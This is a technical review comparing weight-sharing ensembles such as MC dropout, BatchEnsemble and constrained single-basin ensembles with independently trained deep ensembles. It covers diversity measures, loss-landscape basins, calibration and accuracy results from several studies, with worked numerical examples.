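# Weight-sharing ensembles compared with independently trained deep ensembles: accuracy, diversity and cost

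## What the ensembles are and how they are compared

An ensemble is a group of models whose predictions for the same input are combined into one, usually by averaging. Each model is a *member* of the ensemble, and k is the number of members. People build ensembles because the average tends to be more accurate than a typical member, and because disagreement among the members helps them judge how far to trust the prediction. For example, if five networks name five different classes for one photograph, at least four of them are wrong.

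The standard version is the *deep ensemble*, a set of k networks that share an architecture and differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of their training examples. Contestants in image-recognition competitions were already combining networks to raise accuracy. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) proposed using them to estimate uncertainty as well. It trains every network on the whole training set, with a loss that rewards well-judged probabilities, then averages the networks' output probabilities. The paper recommends five networks. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, one network misclassified 22.2 per cent of the test images, five together 19.1 per cent and ten together 18.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the first few members.

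An ensemble of k separate networks needs k times the memory, training and prediction compute of a single network, and these requirements keep growing after the gain has flattened. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.17 million parameters for one ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, and 44.71 million for a deep ensemble of four. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that a fivefold increase can be prohibitive for large models, where even one training run is expensive. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had already suggested trying members that share parameters to get around this problem.

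A *weight-sharing ensemble* follows that suggestion: its members use mostly the same weights and differ only in small parts. The contenders choose different parts.

- Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) trains one network and runs it several times per input, each time with a different random set of units switched off. A relative, Masksembles, uses a few fixed sets.
- BatchEnsemble keeps one weight matrix per layer and gives each member two short vectors that rescale it. This is a *rank-1 perturbation*, because the two vectors multiply out to a matrix of rank one.
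- Other designs share the body of the network and give each member its own output layer or a small added module, called an adapter.

Two other alternatives involve no weight sharing. Snapshot ensembles save copies of one network at several points in a single training run, which reduces training time but not memory use. The other alternative is to use the whole budget for a single larger network.

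### Why averaging helps, and when it does not

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived an exact identity for networks that predict a number. Write f_i for the prediction of member i, f̄ for the average prediction and y for the true value. Then

(f̄ − y)² = average of (f_i − y)² − average of (f_i − f̄)²

In words, the squared error of the ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their predictions. This follows from writing f_i − y as (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

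Suppose the true value is 10 and three members predict 8, 10 and 15. Their squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. The mean prediction is 11, and the members' squared distances from it are 9, 1 and 16, which average 8.67. The difference between the two averages is 1, which is the squared error of predicting 11. The identity implies only that the ensemble's squared error is no higher than its members' average, so a single member can still beat the ensemble, as the one that predicted 10 does here.

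| Predictions (true value 10) | Mean | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 15 | 11 | 9.67 | 8.67 | 1 |
| 11, 11, 11 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 10, 18 | 11 | 29.67 | 28.67 | 1 |
| 8, 10, 21 | 13 | 41.67 | 32.67 | 9 |

Three members that all predict 11 have no spread, and averaging them gains nothing. Krogh and Vedelsby wrote that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. "We want the networks to disagree!" they wrote, provided that the members do not get worse in the process. In the last row, the members do get worse. Moving one prediction from 15 to 21 raises the spread by 24 but the average error by 32, so the ensemble ends up worse. The two effects cancelled in Krogh and Vedelsby's own experiment. They trained five small networks on 200 examples of a square wave and withheld a different 40 examples from each to make the networks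 differ, but the ensemble did no better than when every network saw all the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues lost accuracy when they trained each network on its own random resample, which contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples.

Members' predictions can also spread further apart without changing the ensemble's prediction. Predictions of 5, 10 and 18 have more than three times the variance of 8, 10 and 15, but the same mean. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, found that networks develop this kind of spread when they are trained on the error of their average instead of on their individual errors. Members shift their outputs in opposite directions, which raises measured diversity but cancels out in the average. On four tabular datasets, subtracting a constant from each member's output typically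 removed about half of that diversity and left the ensemble's prediction unchanged. The cancellation generalises poorly to new data. On ImageNet, five ResNet-18 networks trained jointly reached 62.74 per cent accuracy, against 68.10 per cent for five trained independently.

How much diversity helps an ensemble depends on the size of its members. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles of classifiers with objectives that reward or penalise diversity among members. Rewarding diversity helped small networks but harmed large ones such as ResNet-18. They attribute the harm to large networks being confident and right on most inputs, where making members disagree can only worsen predictions. Penalising diversity often did large networks no harm. In a separate comparison of over 1,000 ensembles, using stronger members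 improved performance far more than using more diverse ones. Low diversity is therefore weak evidence against an ensemble, and a weight-sharing method might lower error through either more diverse or better members.

### The measures

Each classifier in an ensemble outputs a probability for every class, and the ensemble averages its members' probabilities for each class. *Accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the class with the highest averaged probability is correct.

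*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class, averaged over the test inputs. Lower is better. The loss on a single input is 0.105 when the right class gets a probability of 0.9, 0.693 when it gets 0.5, and 4.605 when it gets 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average most.

If, for one input, member A gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and member B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.65 and 0.35. If the first class is right, the members' average NLL is 0.511 and the ensemble's is 0.431, a gain of 0.080. If the second class is right, the gain is 0.357. Abe and colleagues call this gain the Jensen gap and use it to measure diversity. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all members make the same prediction. Unlike the spread in the squared-error identity, it depends on the right answer. Wood, Mu and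 colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, warn that people often cite the Krogh-Vedelsby result as the reason all ensembles work, although it covers only squared error with a plain mean. They prove a counterpart for NLL whose diversity term does not depend on the label, but it requires a normalised geometric mean of the probabilities instead of the ordinary mean.

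There is no such guarantee for accuracy. If three members vote on a two-class input and each is independently right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.648. If each is right with probability only 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.352, which is worse than a single member.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence, the probability it gives its predicted class, is from its actual accuracy. Test inputs are grouped into bins by confidence (Zamyatin and colleagues use 15 of equal width), and ECE is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of inputs in the bin. For example, a bin with average confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8 has a gap of 0.1. ECE needs to be read alongside accuracy, because a classifier that gives ten equally common classes a probability of 0.1 each on every input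 has a perfect ECE but is only 10% accurate.

Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, add that ECE is a biased estimate, with a bias that may vary between models. They also warn that comparisons of NLL can mislead, because much of the difference may come from overconfidence that *temperature scaling* removes. This method divides a model's raw class scores by a constant, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. Temperature scaling can reverse a ranking. In their ImageNet tests, giving each member a randomly cropped or flipped version of the image made a deep ensemble's likelihood worse before temperature scaling and better after it.

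Two measures describe how much the members differ in their predictions, which is their *functional diversity*. *Disagreement* is the share of test inputs on which two members predict different classes. On the input above, A picks the first class and B the second, so this input counts as 1. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) uses the full probabilities. It is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, where entropy, minus the sum of p ln p over the classes, is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even one. A has entropy 0.325, B has 0.673, and their average has 0.647, so

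JSD = 0.647 − (0.325 + 0.673)/2 = 0.148

Disagreement and JSD can rank pairs of members differently. If B instead predicts 0.6 and 0.4, disagreement falls to 0 but JSD is still 0.063. If two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, they predict different classes, so disagreement is 1, but JSD is only 0.0002.

The remaining scores concern *out-of-distribution* (OOD) data, inputs from a different source than the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. A good model should be less confident on these inputs, so one can try to detect them with a confidence threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen OOD one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUPR summarises the trade-off between detecting the target inputs and raising false alarms. FPR95 is the share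 of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95 per cent of the familiar ones, so lower is better.

### Data uncertainty and epistemic uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the outcome is noisy or because the model has not learned enough. Noise causes *aleatoric*, or data, uncertainty, which more training examples do not remove. Insufficient learning causes *epistemic* uncertainty, which in principle shrinks as data accumulate. An ensemble offers a way to tell them apart, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) to measure how much its members disagree. If two members both give a coin a 0.5 probability of heads, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.693 nats and the JSD is zero, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one member is certain of heads and the other is certain of tails, the average is the same, but the JSD is 0.693 nats and all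 of the uncertainty is epistemic.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to classification, with the members' average entropy as the aleatoric part. For regression, each member outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the means is the epistemic part. The epistemic part is the same as the spread in the Krogh-Vedelsby identity, which is 8.67 for predictions of 8, 10 and 15.

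Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention, since the same variability may count as either, depending on the model and input features. They also report that JSD has a known weakness as an epistemic score, because it can stay low when members give distinct but diffuse predictions. A low score shows only that the members agree, so an ensemble of near-identical networks can score low even when its predictions are wrong. A single network always scores zero. When Blørstad and colleagues tested one on California housing data outside the range of its training examples, its root-mean-square error rose from about 0.1 to 0.54 while its epistemic score stayed at zero.

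### What counts as a match

Whether a weight-sharing ensemble matches a deep ensemble depends on the measure, the data and the cost considered. On heavily corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zamyatin and colleagues measured effectively the same accuracy for MC dropout (57.8 per cent) and a deep ensemble (57.5 per cent). The deep ensemble had a much better NLL, 1.68 against 2.05, where lower is better. Ashukha and colleagues compared methods by their *deep ensemble equivalent*, the number of separately trained networks that would reach the same temperature-corrected likelihood. Many methods that average dozens of predictions were equivalent to only a few separate networks. This score covers image classification on test data from the same source as the training data, so performance under *distribution shift*, where test inputs differ from the training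 data through corruption or a change of source, has to be tested separately.

The kind of data may matter even more. Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble behaves much like a single network on image benchmarks, and that its members are nearly identical. Blørstad and colleagues found that it matches deep ensembles in prediction and uncertainty estimation on tabular and time-series data.

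Gillis and Trappenberg recommend comparing methods at equal computation where possible, because much of the apparent advantage of ensembles comes with k times more training than a single network. Comparisons also need to report memory, training time and prediction time separately. MC dropout, for example, stores and trains one network but runs it k times for every prediction.

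## Why independently trained networks disagree

The members of a deep ensemble differ only because of randomness in training, yet they make different predictions. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) trained 100 copies of a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10. The copies were about 90 per cent accurate, and pairs of them disagreed on an average of 10.7 per cent of the test images.

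Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, proposed what became the standard explanation. They asked why deep ensembles tend to beat Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over weights and average the predictions of networks drawn from it. They hypothesised that practical Bayesian methods explore the neighbourhood of one solution, while separate training runs reach solutions that compute different functions. Gillis and Trappenberg still gave this account in 2026. If it is right, a weight-sharing ensemble whose members stay close to one solution lacks much of the benefit of a deep ensemble.

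### Basins and the barriers between them

A network's loss is like a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that point. Training moves downhill. A *basin* is a connected region of low loss where one can move in a straight line without the loss rising.

To test whether two trained networks share a basin, researchers average their weights in varying proportions and measure the loss of each resulting network. Write θ_A and θ_B for the two sets of weights, L for the loss and λ for the proportion taken from B. The *loss barrier* is the largest excess of the loss over a straight line drawn between the two end values:

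barrier = max over λ of { L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − [(1 − λ)L(θ_A) + λL(θ_B)] }

If two networks each have a loss of 0.3 and the network with their averaged weights has a loss of 2.3, the barrier between them is at least 2.0. Two networks with a barrier near zero are *linearly connected*, and researchers usually treat them as lying in the same basin.

Independently trained networks of ordinary width are rarely linearly connected. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained five ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, each about 93 per cent accurate. Averaging the five sets of weights in random proportions produced networks that were on average 72 percentage points less accurate than the original five.

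A barrier between two networks does not prove that they compute different functions. Renumbering a network's hidden units and moving their connections with them changes the weights but not the predictions, so two networks that compute the same function can lie far apart with a barrier between them. Lion and colleagues tried to remove this effect by reordering the units of their five networks to match one another. This reduced the shortfall from 72 points to 15 on CIFAR-10, but only from 68 to 41 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

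Two networks can compute different functions even when no loss barrier separates them. Independent solutions can usually be joined by a curved path along which the loss stays low. Fort and colleagues built such a path and found that accuracy stayed fairly constant along it while the predictions changed. They therefore compared networks by their predictions as well as their weights.

### One run, its surroundings and separate runs

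*Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* reports experiments with three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent. It compares pairs of trained networks by how often their predictions differ and by the cosine similarity of their weights. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two sets of weights; it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

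One study compared checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at successive points in a single training run, with networks trained from different random starts. The checkpoints were largely similar in both weights and predictions. The networks from different starts had weights almost at right angles to each other, and their predictions differed much more than those of the checkpoints.

Next came networks sampled from the surroundings of one finished solution, which is roughly what many Bayesian methods average over. Fort and colleagues used four samplers:

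- The random-direction sampler moves the trained weights various distances in a random direction.
- The dropout sampler switches off random units of the trained network.
- The diagonal Gaussian sampler computes the mean and standard deviation of each weight over the last steps of training, then draws every weight independently.
- The low-rank Gaussian sampler draws only along the few directions in which the recent weights varied most, so that weights change together.

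Some of these samples lay far from the original weights, but their predictions stayed close to the original network's. In two-dimensional maps that place networks with similar predictions near each other, the samples clustered around their own training run and did not overlap with any other run.

The differences also appeared on unfamiliar data. Fort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, tested them on house numbers from the SVHN dataset, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and measured the JSD between five networks from each source.

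| Source of the networks | JSD on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| One training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Networks from separate runs differed about 2.5 times as much as those from the best sampler and 11 times as much as those from the diagonal Gaussian. The ratios are safer to use than the values, because the printed formula sums the five networks' divergences instead of averaging them. If the calculation followed the formula, the values are five times the JSD defined earlier. The list has no SVHN figure for dropout.

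Fort and colleagues also combined the two approaches by sampling around each of several separately trained solutions, and concluded that the benefits were complementary. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested this conclusion with larger ensembles. They trained each network 30 times, using two image datasets, a film-review sentiment dataset and a molecular-property dataset, and added samples around each solution by three methods. They scored predictions mainly by NLL.

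Sampling helped single networks a great deal. When Jordahn and colleagues ranked five methods from 1 (best) to 5, a plain network averaged 4.6 and SWAG, a Gaussian sampler, averaged 1.4. With 20 members, the plain deep ensemble averaged 2.2 and SWAG 3.1. Some combinations of sampling and ensembling kept a slight lead, but only on the molecular data. The combinations did a little better on out-of-distribution data, but often predicted worse on ordinary test data. Samples from around a solution therefore seem to help when there are few separate solutions, and to add little once there are ten or twenty.

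### Whether the random start or the data order matters more

A random seed sets both a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Fort and colleagues varied the two separately and found that each made predictions differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect. The order of the examples mattered more at higher learning rates, where each training step changed the weights more.

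Summers and Dinneen got a different answer from their 14-layer classifier, with 100 training runs for each condition:

| What varied between runs | Disagreement (%) | Accuracy gain from averaging two networks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | 10.7 | 1.82 |
| Data order only | 10.6 | 1.81 |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6 | 1.82 |
| All sources of randomness | 10.7 | 1.82 |

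Changing the last bit of a single starting weight caused as much disagreement between trained networks as replacing every starting weight. The same held for other architectures on CIFAR-10 and for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. On MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, changing one bit caused about half the usual disagreement, 0.30 per cent compared with 0.56 per cent.

The length of training explains some of the conflict. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the experiment with a small ResNet and multiplied one random starting weight by 1.001. In short runs, pairs of networks that differed only in that weight disagreed on 7.0 to 7.5 per cent of test images, against about 8.5 per cent for pairs with entirely different seeds. After 128 passes through the data, the figures were 5.14 and 5.19 per cent. Jordan also says the result of Fort and colleagues applies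 to learning rates below the optimum. So for networks trained fully at a good learning rate, the random start has no special role, because training amplifies any small difference until it is as large as the difference between two unrelated runs.

Most of this sensitivity comes very early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a ResNet-20 on the same examples in the same order, with all other randomness removed, and added noise to the weights of one copy at different points in training. At the very start, changing a single weight produced a large loss barrier between the finished networks. After 0.5 per cent of training, the same noise had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large noise, a tenth of the scale of the starting weights, produced any barrier. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers, which suggests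 that the copies had learned different functions, although a better matching method might still align them.

Networks can still diverge after this early period. Summers and Dinneen kept their copies identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as when the copies differed from the start. However, they measured the spread of accuracy rather than barriers, and they kept training random to the end, whereas Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights only once. Both findings can hold if networks can share a basin and still make different errors.

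### The diversity-accuracy plane

A useful ensemble member is accurate and also disagrees often with the other members. Disagreement alone is not enough, because a classifier that guesses at random among ten classes disagrees with any other classifier on 90 per cent of inputs. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted each network's accuracy against its disagreement with a reference network. They divided the disagreement by the network's error rate, since a network that makes more errors has more chances to disagree.

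They also drew two limiting curves. For the upper one, suppose that the reference network is right with probability a*, the other network is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. There are C classes, and a wrong prediction is equally likely to be any of the C − 1 wrong classes. Four cases are possible:

- Both are right, with probability a*a, and they agree.
- Only the reference is right, with probability a*(1 − a), and they disagree.
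- Only the other network is right, with probability (1 − a*)a, and they disagree.
- Both are wrong, with probability (1 − a*)(1 − a). They pick the same wrong class with probability 1/(C − 1), so they disagree with probability (C − 2)/(C − 1).

Adding up the disagreements gives

disagreement = a*(1 − a) + (1 − a*)a + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Two classifiers that are each 95 per cent accurate on ten classes, with unrelated errors, would disagree on 0.0475 + 0.0475 + 0.0025 × 8/9 = 0.0972 of images, or about 9.7 per cent. Dividing by the error rate of 0.05 gives a height of 1.94 on the plot. Disagreement can be higher, since two such classifiers that never erred on the same image would disagree on 10 per cent.

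The lower curve describes a network that is only a damaged copy of the reference. Suppose that each of the reference's predictions changes to a random other class with probability p. The copy's accuracy is then

a = a*(1 − p) + (1 − a*)p/(C − 1)

and its disagreement with the reference is p itself. Solving for p gives (C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1). If the reference is 95 per cent accurate and the copy 90 per cent, they disagree on 5.3 per cent of inputs, against 14.4 per cent if their errors were independent. A copy that loses no accuracy does not disagree at all.

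Networks sampled around one solution disagreed more as they lost accuracy. Separately trained networks disagreed more than these at the same or better accuracy, and the gap was larger on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and with more powerful networks. Even so, their disagreement stayed below the upper limit.

At 90 per cent accuracy the limit for independent errors is 18.9 per cent disagreement, but the classifiers of Summers and Dinneen disagreed on only 10.7 per cent of images. Networks share many of their errors because some images are hard for all of them. A theorem by Jiang and colleagues, for which Jordan gives a short proof, predicts that the disagreement rate equals the error rate if training is calibrated. Calibrated here means that among the images that a share q of all possible training runs assign to class c, a share q belong to class c. For the proof, let q_c be the share of runs that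 assign a given image to class c. Two runs agree on that image with probability equal to the sum of the q_c². Under calibration, a run's prediction matches the true label as often as it matches another run's prediction, so the two rates are equal.

By this rule, two separately trained networks with 95 per cent accuracy should disagree on about 5 per cent of images, roughly half of the 9.7 per cent limit. The CIFAR-10 figures fit the rule well, with 10.7 per cent disagreement at 10 per cent error. The rule is only approximate. The ResNet-18 networks that Summers and Dinneen trained on ImageNet erred on 28.1 per cent of images but disagreed on 20.7 per cent. The error rate is still a more realistic benchmark than the upper limit for judging how much the members of a weight-sharing ensemble disagree.

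### Ensembles confined to one basin

None of this shows that ensemble members must lie in different basins to be diverse. Lion and colleagues tested that claim by building ensembles whose members all stay in one basin. They relied on an earlier finding that if a network is copied after some early point in training, and the copies continue with different data orders, they end up linearly connected. For a *constrained ensemble*, they trained one ResNet-20 up to such a point, made five copies, and trained each copy to the end with its own data order. They made the copies after 10 of 110 passes through the data on CIFAR-10, 40 of 190 on CIFAR-100, and 30 of 130 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

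The copies shared a basin. Averaging their weights in random proportions lowered accuracy by 0.14 points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on the other two datasets. The ensembles nearly matched deep ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 but fell two to three points short on the harder datasets. The table gives average member accuracy first and ensemble accuracy second, in per cent.

| Dataset | Deep ensemble | Constrained ensemble | Distilled, one basin | Distilled, separate starts |
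|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.01 / 94.43 | 93.15 / 94.17 | 93.67 / 94.46 | 93.54 / 94.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.44 / 78.15 | 73.53 / 75.92 | 75.33 / 77.56 | 75.20 / 78.42 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 55.36 / 62.85 | 55.80 / 59.83 | 58.69 / 62.61 | 58.65 / 63.29 |

The members of the constrained ensembles were as accurate as separately trained networks, so the constrained ensembles did worse because their members' errors overlapped more. On CIFAR-100, averaging five members raised accuracy by 2.4 points in the constrained ensemble and 4.7 in the deep ensemble. On Tiny ImageNet, the gains were 4.0 and 7.5 points. Averaging within a single basin thus gave about half of the deep ensemble's gain on these two datasets, compared with about 70 per cent on CIFAR-10. Splitting the copies later in training made them more similar and the ensemble less accurate.

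This is much better than one would expect from the samplers of Fort and colleagues. Lion and colleagues point to the difference in timing. The samplers start from a finished network, whereas the constrained copies separate after 9 to 23 per cent of training and train independently from then on.

They then asked whether one basin contains better ensembles that ordinary training fails to find. Starting from the early checkpoint of one deep-ensemble member, they used *distillation* to train copies, each of which learned to reproduce the output probabilities of a different member while also fitting the correct labels. The copies remained linearly connected, or nearly so, and their ensembles came close to the deep ensembles in accuracy, with 77.56 against 78.15 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 62.61 against 62.85 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. They were also about as robust on corrupted CIFAR-100 images.

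Distillation can improve a network even when its teacher is no better, so Lion and colleagues also applied it to deep ensembles with separate initializations. These ensembles improved by at most 0.44 points, and the team concluded that distillation's general benefit was unlikely to explain the recovery. They see the recovery as evidence that a single basin can hold knowledge from other basins.

The members' accuracies complicate this reading. The single-basin ensembles closed the gap because their members became more accurate, while averaging them helped no more than before. On CIFAR-100, distillation within one basin raised the average member's accuracy by 1.8 points and the ensemble's by 1.6. Averaging the members added 2.2 points after distillation, compared with 2.4 before, and the pattern was similar on the other datasets. These results fit Abe and colleagues' finding that stronger members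 matter more than more diverse ones.

The experiment does show that one basin can hold five networks whose average nearly equals a deep ensemble. But finding them this way doesn't save compute, because it requires training the deep ensemble first. The result was also weaker for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-100, their constrained ensemble reached 57.81 per cent accuracy, the distilled one 58.70 and the deep ensemble 59.88. Although the members share a basin, each has its own full set of weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much diversity survives when members share most of their weights.

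### How well basins predict diversity

Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, found a larger accuracy penalty for staying in one basin. They trained networks on halves of CIFAR-10. With a 22-layer ResNet, ensembles drawn from one basin reached 72.18 per cent accuracy, and ensembles from different random starts reached 78.16 per cent. Pairs from one basin gave the same wrong answer on 19.7 per cent of test images, compared with 10.5 per cent for pairs from different starts. However, the members from one basin were points on the straight line between two trained networks, so these ensembles also contained much less independent training. The comparison with Lion and colleagues suggests that the amount of independent training matters as much as the basin.

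In the same study, two simple fully connected networks could have weight vectors almost at right angles and still be linearly connected. A low cosine similarity is therefore poor evidence that two networks lie in different basins.

Very wide networks further weaken the link between basins and functions, because two of them can make different errors even when no loss barrier separates them. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, build on a 2026 result by Ito and colleagues showing that independently trained networks can become linearly connected through width alone, without any reordering of units, once temperature scaling has corrected their confidence. In the idealised explanation, each network's weights barely respond to the other's activations, so a network halfway between them carries out both computations side by side. Its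 third-layer output, for example, is one eighth of the sum of the two original third-layer outputs. Temperature scaling corrects this shrinkage at the final layer, so the halfway network behaves much like an ensemble of the two.

An ensemble sampled around the point halfway between two networks can also predict worse than one sampled around either network. Ryum and Kang trained ResNet-20 networks up to 32 times the normal width, with a learned amount of random noise on each weight, and averaged predictions over many noisy copies. Widening the networks lowered the barrier for the noise-free weights, but the barrier for the averaged predictions stayed large. Halfway between two wide networks, the noise was almost four times as strong relative to the signal, measured by squared size, as it was at either end. Halving the standard deviation of the noise there removed most of the accuracy loss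 in the widest networks. So a straight path of low loss between two solutions does not guarantee that an ensemble sampled around a point on it will predict well.

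## Monte Carlo dropout and other ensembles of subnetworks

Some alternatives to a deep ensemble store only about as many weights as a single network and use parts of that network as ensemble members. Each member is a *subnetwork*, the part of the network that remains when some units or connections are turned off. Subnetworks that overlap heavily tend to make the same predictions, but because the number of weights is fixed, subnetworks that do not overlap must be small and may be less accurate.

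### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from fitting their training data too closely. Training switches each unit off at random with a fixed probability, the *dropout rate*, so the network cannot depend on any one unit. At prediction time, people normally leave every unit on, scale the weights down to compensate, and run the network once. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed keeping the random switching on for predictions too. MC dropout works as follows:

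1. For each training example, draw a *mask* for every layer, which is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per unit. A zero switches that unit off.
2. Compute the loss with the remaining units and update their weights. Continue with new masks until training ends.
3. To predict, run the trained network T times on the same input, with new random masks each time.
4. Average the T outputs, and use their spread as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

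In a layer with n inputs, m outputs and a shared m by n matrix W, pass t uses the matrix

W_t = W diag(z_t)

where z_t is a random list of n ones and zeros, and each entry is 1 with probability p. The dropout rate is 1 − p. A zero removes one column of W, and with it every connection from one input unit. If f(x; W_t) is the network's output on pass t, the prediction is

average prediction = (1/T) × [f(x; W_1) + … + f(x; W_T)]

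so T plays the part of k.

The average output over dropout masks can differ from the output of the usual single pass. For example, a unit might add two inputs of 1 with weights 4 and 2, subtract 3, and replace any negative result with zero. If each input is dropped with probability 0.5, the four equally likely masks give outputs of 3, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.5. The usual single pass halves the weights and gives 2 + 1 − 3 = 0.

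For regression, Gal and Ghahramani add a constant noise term to that variance:

predictive variance = 1/τ + variance of the T outputs, with τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and l is a prior guess at how slowly the function varies. The noise term is the same for every input, so differences in uncertainty between inputs come only from the spread of predictions across passes.

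In "Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation", Gal and Ghahramani argue that dropout training approximates Bayesian inference. A Bayesian neural network learns a distribution over weights from the data, called the *posterior*. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so researchers search a simpler family of distributions for the closest match. In the family that Gal and Ghahramani chose, each column of a weight matrix is at random either a learned column or all zeros. They showed that finding the closest match to the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions, amounts to minimising the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay. On this reading, ordinary dropout training already fits an approximate posterior, and each dropout mask draws one sample from it.

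The argument does not guarantee that the approximation is close. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the dropout rate sets both the strength of regularisation and the size of the network's uncertainty, so changing one changes the other. They also describe the approximate posterior as concentrated around a single solution, whereas Gal and Ghahramani call it highly multi-modal, meaning it has many separate peaks. Both descriptions are right, because each combination of kept and deleted columns is a separate peak, but every peak consists of parts of the same trained matrices.

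Gal and Ghahramani first tested the method beyond the range of its training data. They trained networks with four or five hidden layers of 1,024 units on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far from the data, ordinary dropout confidently predicted an implausible value. MC dropout was also wrong, but its predictions varied widely from pass to pass. This variation grew with distance from the data in networks with ReLU units but stayed bounded in networks with tanh units, because the output of a tanh unit is itself bounded. The plots used 1,000 passes, but ten gave a reasonable estimate of the mean.

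They then compared MC dropout with two other approximate Bayesian methods on ten small and medium-sized regression datasets. MC dropout had the best test log-likelihood on all ten, and the lowest or equal lowest root-mean-square error on nine. The comparison included no deep ensemble. It also used dropout rates of only 0.05 and 0.005, on networks with 50 hidden units. At a rate of 0.005, about 78 per cent of masks leave all 50 hidden units on, so most passes hardly differ. On the Boston housing data, removing dropout raised the error only from 2.97 to 3.07, a difference smaller than the standard error of 0.19.

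### Why the members resemble one another

Zhang, Gao and Sabuncu (2021), in *Ex uno plures*, attribute the gap between MC dropout and deep ensembles to weak members and a lack of diversity. They argue that extensive weight sharing and joint training cause both.

The dropout rate determines how much two members share. If each unit is kept with probability p, two independent masks both keep it with probability p², and at least one keeps it with probability 2p − p². The masks therefore share a fraction p/(2 − p) of the units that either uses. At the dropout rates that Zhang and colleagues give as typical, 0.1 to 0.2, this overlap is 82 to 67 per cent. At a rate of 0.5 it falls to 33 per cent, but each member then has only half the units, and Zhang and colleagues warn that higher rates often make individual members much worse.

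Joint training also makes the members more alike. A layer of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible masks, so training almost never uses the same mask twice, and no member is trained separately. Each update also changes weights that other masks will use later. Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues (2020), in *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, argue that every unit must therefore work with any random selection of other units, which pushes different masks towards the same predictions. Consistent with this, Fort and colleagues found that networks sampled by dropout stay close to the original network's predictions.

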